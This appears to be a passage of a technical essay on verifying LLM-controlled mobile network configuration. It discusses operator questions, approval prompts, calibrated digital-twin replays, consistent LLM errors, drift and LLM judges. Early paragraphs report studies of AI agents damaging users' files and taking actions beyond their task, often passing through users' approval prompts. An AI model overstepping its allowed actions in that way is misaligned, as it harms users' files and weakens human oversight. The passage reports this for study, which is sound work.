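Asking the operator questions need not add much time. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, participants took 284 seconds per task when they judged tests first and 328 seconds when they didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their answers left them with fewer programs to read, which made up for the time spent answering.

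It is hard to keep people reading approval prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), failures in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects.

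People also approve harmful actions that they do see. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of the permission prompts for actions that went beyond the task, depending on how the system chose which actions to ask about. The rate was highest when the system used participants' own rules to choose, but those rules also changed which actions participants were asked about, so they may not have caused the difference.

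Fewer manual approvals don't always mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. These users save their attention for the moments that seem to need it, which works only if they can see what the agent is doing.

The wording of the prompt probably matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a speed limit of 0.2 Mbps looks harmless to an operator who doesn't know how many phones will be in the cell. Asking the operator to choose between predicted results supplies this information and leaves no "approve" button to press by habit. An operator in a hurry could still always pick the first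 option, so the engineer should vary the order and check whether it affects the answers.

### Decisions that leave time to ask

Whether a question is worth its cost depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If the most likely reading is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L* and asking costs *c*, the system should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

If the system's guess has a probability *p* of 0.8 of being right and answering a question takes the operator one minute, asking saves time on average when a wrong guess would waste more than five minutes. KnowNo doesn't make this comparison. Its target success rate counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl or a metal bowl in a microwave.

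Delay is part of *c*, so the system can't ask the operator about decisions that must be made quickly. In the Ericsson system described earlier, a person can answer a question before the interpreter passes on its template, but can't approve each of the controller's split-second adjustments.

The operator can often settle such decisions in advance. In the afternoon, the engineer can ask whether the station should refuse new phones or slow existing ones if the cell fills up, and the controller can apply the answer at half-time without consulting anybody. This works only for situations that somebody thought to simulate. If nobody ran the twin with a failed mast, nobody will have asked the operator what to do about one.

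In an emergency, the system can act on one reading while it asks the operator, and it should start with the reading that is easiest to undo. The station can restore a slowed phone to full speed within seconds, but it can't undo the medical crew's missed call. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, and the same information would help an operator decide which questions need an answer now.

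## What the guarantees cover and what they leave out

Suppose two operators send the request "keep video calls smooth in the stadium cell tonight without cutting anyone off" on the same evening. The first is thinking of the medical crew and would let spectators' calls freeze to protect the hospital link. The second wants every caller treated alike. Because the requests are identical, a program derives the same variants from both, and the system is as likely to take any given action for one operator as for the other. If it shares capacity evenly, it does what the second operator wanted and fails the first. A check that uses only the request, the variants and the actions can't distinguish the success from the failure.

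Suppose each operator is equally likely to have sent the request, and the check passes the system with probability *q*. Passing is correct for the second operator and wrong for the first, so the check is right with probability *q* for the second and 1 − *q* for the first. Its overall chance of being right is therefore one half, whatever *q* is. Running more variants or using a better LLM to write them doesn't change this.

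The argument assumes that the system and the tester have no other information that depends on the intent. A note in the standing instructions that the hospital link comes first would help reveal the intent, as would a record of the first operator's past complaints. The variants can also help reveal it if the operators choose them themselves. Someone who asks what would have happened with "even if that means cutting some people off" probably minds frozen video more than lost connections.

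Software engineers face a version of this problem in *intent formalization*, which means turning an informal request into a specification that a program can check. *Intent Formalization* gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Only the user can say whether the correct specification keeps one copy of the repeated number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or removes it entirely, giving 1, 3, 4.

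Mathematical proof doesn't remove this difficulty. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program proved to always produce output in increasing order. If the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, the program can discard half of them and still pass. The paper's tool has an LLM explain the specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, so the explanation can't just repeat it. The same technique could show that a base station's configuration differs from the operator's request, but not that the request differs from what the operator intended.

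### A misunderstanding that passes every test

The system can also misread a word in the same way every time. Suppose the operator expects "tonight" to last until the stadium has emptied, at about 1 a.m., but the LLM always takes it to end at midnight:

| Test | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request with "this evening" | The same configuration, ending at midnight | Pass |
| Change "tonight" to "tomorrow night" | The same settings a day later, ending at midnight | Pass |
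| Change "tonight" to "until 1 a.m." | Only the end time changes | Pass |
| Leave out the cell | The system asks which cell | Pass |
| Replay the evening with "even if that means cutting some people off" | An accurate report of what the system would have done | Pass |

Video calls then start to freeze just after midnight. The tests compare the system's actions with one another, so they miss an error that all the actions share. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still gives the correct temperature difference between two rooms. The third test comes closest to exposing the mistake, but only if somebody looks at the end time and knows it should not have changed.

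LLMs do make mistakes this consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put science and trivia questions to nine Qwen and Llama models. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further answers, sampled at temperature 0.5, all had the same meaning. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether variation between answers could reveal the errors. When the errors were inconsistent, this method rated a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are low partly because they selected these errors for their lack of variation. The method can do worse than guessing because some correct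 answers vary.

A second model can help with this kind of error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, though Llama is five times larger, so greater knowledge may explain some of the difference. Tan and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the second model's internal state, and combining it with a similar classifier for the first model improved detection. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of ranking a wrong answer as more doubtful than a correct one rose from 79% to 87%. But these were factual questions with known answers. A second LLM might flag "tonight" as vague, but it has no access to information about the medical crew.

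### Where the missing information comes from

To tell the two operators apart, the engineer needs information that would differ between them. Labelled intents provide it, as in KnowNo, where people stated which action they had wanted in each example. An answer to a question about the medical crew also provides it, and so does a demonstration if the two operators would demonstrate different things.

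An engineer can reuse these answers as tests. *Intent Formalization* recommends checking that a specification accepts every approved result and rejects altered versions of those results. The second check matters because a specification can be too permissive. Expert reviewers had labelled as "strong" one GPT-4 specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result would always satisfy it.

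A station that admits no phones satisfies the rule "never disconnect a phone". An operator who describes only evenings when the service worked well might not rule this out, so the engineer should also ask for examples of unacceptable results. Even then, the examples cover only the situations somebody thought of.

### An average over many evenings

The guarantee for sets of replayed reports covers only what the system would have done. Its permitted failure rate, ε, is an average across evenings. If a mast fails on 5% of evenings and ε is 10%, the set could fail on all of those evenings and still meet the guarantee, as long as it fails on no more than 5.3% of the others.

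Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, make the same point with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could still be wrong for every patient under 25. A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them, but earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that no useful method can offer this without assumptions about the data. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, no two patients are exactly alike, so the data can't rule out a sudden change in outcomes at one particular combination of characteristics. A method that guaranteed 95% for each patient would have to give ranges of infinite average width for almost every patient.

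That proof is about numerical predictions, but an operator with a written report has the same difficulty because no evening in the calibration data exactly matches the one in question.

A weaker guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases, without naming the groups in advance. The obvious way to provide it is to lower the overall error rate. For example, an overall rate of 0.5% keeps the error rate at or below 10% in any group with at least 5% of cases, even if all the errors fall in that group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. Calibrating to a 0.5% limit with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes at least 598 episodes without a failure, compared with 29 for a 10% limit.

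Calibrating by group is more practical. The engineer names the groups beforehand, such as ordinary evenings, matches, concerts and mast failures, and calibrates each one separately. The 10% limit then applies within each group, though still not to a particular evening. For all four limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each group needs at least 42 episodes, or 168 in total, even if no episode fails. Farzaneh and colleagues had 150 for calibration. On a network where masts rarely fail, the engineer would have to simulate most of the mast-failure episodes.

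### When the network changes

The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases, but mobile networks change. Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, studied more than four years of daily measurements from up to 898 base stations in and around a large US city. They trained several kinds of model to forecast figures such as traffic and throughput 180 days ahead, and the accuracy of every kind changed over time. Errors in traffic volume forecasts jumped in April 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown, fell back later that year, and then rose gradually from March 2021. Frequent retraining on recent data wasn't enough to fix the problem and sometimes made the forecasts worse.

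The study tested forecasts rather than sets of replayed reports, so it doesn't show how quickly a calibrated error rate would become wrong. It does suggest that engineers shouldn't rely on one calibration for years. Changes can also be local. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) points out that crowds at special events can change the traffic in particular cells while the network as a whole looks stable. An error rate measured across the whole network could hide a problem at the stadium.

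If only the mix of cases has changed, the engineer can reweight the calibration episodes. Suppose 10% of those episodes were matches, and the sets failed in 30% of the matches and 5% of the rest. The average failure rate is 7.5%, which is under a limit of 10%. If half of the operator's future questions are about matches, the rate will be 17.5%. The engineer can calculate this without running new episodes, by giving each match a weight of 5 and each other episode a weight of about 0.56 to reproduce the new mix.

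*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this method. The first is that the relationship between the circumstances and the outcome stays the same, which no longer holds if a software update changes how the scheduler works. The second is that the calibration data include every kind of case that can now occur. The first mast failure breaks this assumption, because reweighting cannot make up for a kind of case missing from the data. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers shifts between known groups, as in the stadium example. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) extends reweighting to the kind of guarantee that Farzaneh and colleagues use, which includes a stated confidence in the calibration itself.

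Reweighting also makes the data less informative. In the example, 15 matches out of 150 episodes account for half of the total weight. The 150 weighted episodes are worth about 54 unweighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

Online recalibration makes fewer assumptions about how the network changes. With a target miss rate of 10%, the program enlarges the sets after each miss and shrinks them after each success, and the adjustment after a miss is nine times as large. The adjustments balance when one set in ten misses, so the long-run miss rate tends towards 10% as long as larger sets can still contain the true outcome. However, the program needs feedback on whether each prediction was right, which is impossible to get for a request that nobody sent. The engineer can instead run a new calibration when the twin gets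 worse at reproducing what actually happened.

Recalibrating too often wastes resources, but waiting too long is risky. In *ADORN*, Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide when to retrain a traffic-forecasting model. By the end of training, the program retrained the model one to three times per run, compared with eight for a policy that retrained at every opportunity. A similar program could trigger recalibration of the replays, although its designers would have to choose how much error to tolerate between recalibrations.

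### When operators choose what to ask

Operators usually ask about an evening when something went wrong, and they choose a variant that they hope would have prevented it. GPT-4 wrote the variants in Farzaneh and colleagues' calibration data before anybody had seen a result, so operators' questions may be harder or easier than the ones in the data.

If an operator acts only on the replays with the greatest predicted improvement, the error rate among them is likely to be higher than the overall rate. This is because a large predicted improvement can come from an error in the twin as well as from a better request. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replays are wrong, and the operator acts on the 50 with the greatest predicted improvement. If 20 of those 50 are wrong, the operator faces an error rate of 40%, although the overall rate is 10%.

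The effect can be large. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery dataset in which the predictions had a nominal error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the compounds they singled out as active were inactive. Trusting only small sets is also a form of selection, so the guarantee doesn't imply that 90% of the single-report sets are right.

Jin and Ren calibrate on the cases that the same rule would have selected. This restores the guaranteed average for the selected cases, but a program must be able to apply the rule to the calibration data. The rule could be "evenings with more than 50 complaints" but not "evenings that worried me". Calibrating this way again shrinks the sample. If the rule selects 5% of cases, only seven or eight of 150 calibration episodes remain, and even the simplest form of conformal calibration needs nine for a 90% guarantee.

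Comparing several requests increases the risk too. If an operator replays an evening under five different requests, each with a 10% error rate, the guarantee allows at least one of the five sets to be wrong up to half the time. Keeping the combined rate at 10% means holding each request to 2%, which takes at least 149 calibration episodes without a failure.

### Which report is right, and who decides

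The guarantee doesn't identify which report is acceptable, so a varied set can be hard to use. For example, the three reports in a set might predict smooth video, frozen video and a complete loss of service. If 90% of such sets contain exactly one acceptable report and the rest contain none, an operator who picks a report at random will be right only 30% of the time.

Farzaneh and colleagues suggest that users could instead take actions that suit every outcome in the set. For example, the operator could choose the request whose worst predicted report is still tolerable. This uses the guarantee properly, because the operator doesn't need to know which report is right. But a single far-fetched report can rule out a good request, which can make the operator too cautious.

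An LLM judge also decides what counts as "acceptable", and Farzaneh and colleagues report no human check of its decisions. If the judge rejects 8% of sets, but a person would also reject 5% of the sets it passed, the real failure rate is 12.6%. Larger sets give the judge more chances to make this mistake. If it wrongly accepts 3% of bad reports and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of five bad reports about 14% of the time.

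Checking the judge against a person can account for this. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 randomly chosen sets that passed, from episodes not used in the calibration, and agrees with all of them. With 95% confidence, the engineer would reject no more than 3% of passed sets. If the calibration limits the share of sets the judge would reject to 7%, the engineer would then reject at most 10%. Confidence in this combined limit falls from 95% to 90%, because either the calibration or the review could have given too favorable a result by chance. At five minutes per set, the review takes just over eight hours, and the engineer has to repeat it if the judge or the type of report changes.

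For network reports, it would be better to replace the judge with a program where possible. The program can test whether the predicted throughput is within 0.5 Mbps of the true value and the predicted delay within 5 milliseconds. Someone would still have to choose those margins and check that the prose describes the numbers correctly.

### Truth from an emulator

Calibration requires the true report for each variant. Farzaneh and colleagues could obtain these reports only because the network they treated as real was a simulation. The stated error rate therefore applies to the simulated network, and a live network may introduce additional error that the calibration doesn't measure.

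Records from the live network can't fully close this gap. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) defines a twin as correct if it gives the right distribution of outcomes for every possible sequence of actions. The paper shows that recorded data can't certify this without strong assumptions. The records contain only the outcomes of actions people took, and people had reasons for choosing those actions. If operators limit background traffic mainly on crowded evenings, the records will show limits alongside poor service even if the limits help.

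Records can still show that a twin is wrong. Suppose operators imposed limits on 60% of match evenings, and 80% of video calls on those evenings were smooth. If they had also imposed limits on the other 40%, the share of smooth calls on those evenings could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. With limits on every match evening, the average share of smooth calls must therefore lie between 0.6 × 80% = 48% and 48% + 40% = 88%. A twin that predicts 95% is wrong, unless sampling error in the records accounts for the difference. Predictions of 50% and 70% are both consistent with the records.

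Cornish and colleagues developed bounds of this kind for sequences of actions and used them to test a simulator of human physiology against records from intensive-care patients. Their test doesn't require knowing why the doctors chose each treatment. But it can't confirm that a twin is accurate, and the ranges are often wide.

An engineer who needs more could randomly choose which evenings have limits. The operators' reasons would then no longer affect that choice, so the engineer could check the twin's average predictions directly, but this would mean experimenting on customers. A twin that passed this check would still meet only Cornish and colleagues' definition, which concerns the distribution of outcomes over many evenings, whereas a replay has to predict one particular evening.

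### Ambiguous requests and refusals

The guarantee also covers only clear requests, because Farzaneh and colleagues discarded an unstated number of ambiguous ones before calibrating. If 20% of an operator's requests are ambiguous and the sets fail on 10% of the clear ones, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

The calibration could have included the ambiguous requests. Even for an ambiguous request, what the system would have done is well defined, so rerunning the simulation reports it correctly. Including these requests would have extended the guarantee and tested the replay of the LLM's choices, but testing whether the system understood them would also require a record of what each operator meant.

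Another option is to withhold the prediction in doubtful cases. Farzaneh and colleagues' method can abstain only for the system as a whole, not for one difficult request. An engineer could add a rule that withholds the prediction when an evening's measurements fall outside the range seen in calibration, or when the request has several readings. The operator would then see fewer misleading reports, but also fewer reports on unusual evenings, when they need them most. Because the rule changes which cases receive a prediction, the engineer has to calibrate on the cases it lets through.

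### The checks compared

| Check | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings that all produce the same action | An upper limit on the share of rewordings that would change the action | The engineer drew the rewordings independently from those that operators use |
| Changing one detail | Nothing general, but a failure shows that the system mishandled that change | The engineer worked out the correct response beforehand |
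| Replaying the LLM's action | The action that the same LLM would have produced with the same random draws | The system stored its noise, and the model and the computation are unchanged |
| Calibrated set of replayed reports | An acceptable report in at least 1 − ε of cases on average, with confidence 1 − δ | Future cases resemble the calibration cases, the emulator matches the network, and the judge is reliable |
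| Calibration by group | The same average within each group | The engineer chose the groups beforehand and has enough episodes in each |
| Reweighting | The same average for a new mix of cases | Outcomes in given circumstances are unchanged, the old data cover the new cases, and the weights are accurate |
| Calibration on selected cases | The promised average among the cases selected | A program can apply the selection rule to the calibration data |
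| Online recalibration | A long-run error rate near the target | The true outcome becomes known after each prediction, and larger sets can catch it |
| Testing the twin against records | A limited chance of rejecting a correct twin | The recorded episodes are independent and of the same kind |
| Calibration on labelled intents, as in KnowNo | The intended action is among the options in a chosen share of cases | The labels are correct, and new requests resemble the labelled ones |
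| Asking the operator to choose a result | No stated error rate, but direct evidence of what this operator wants | The choices include the right one, their predicted results are accurate, and the operator reads them carefully |
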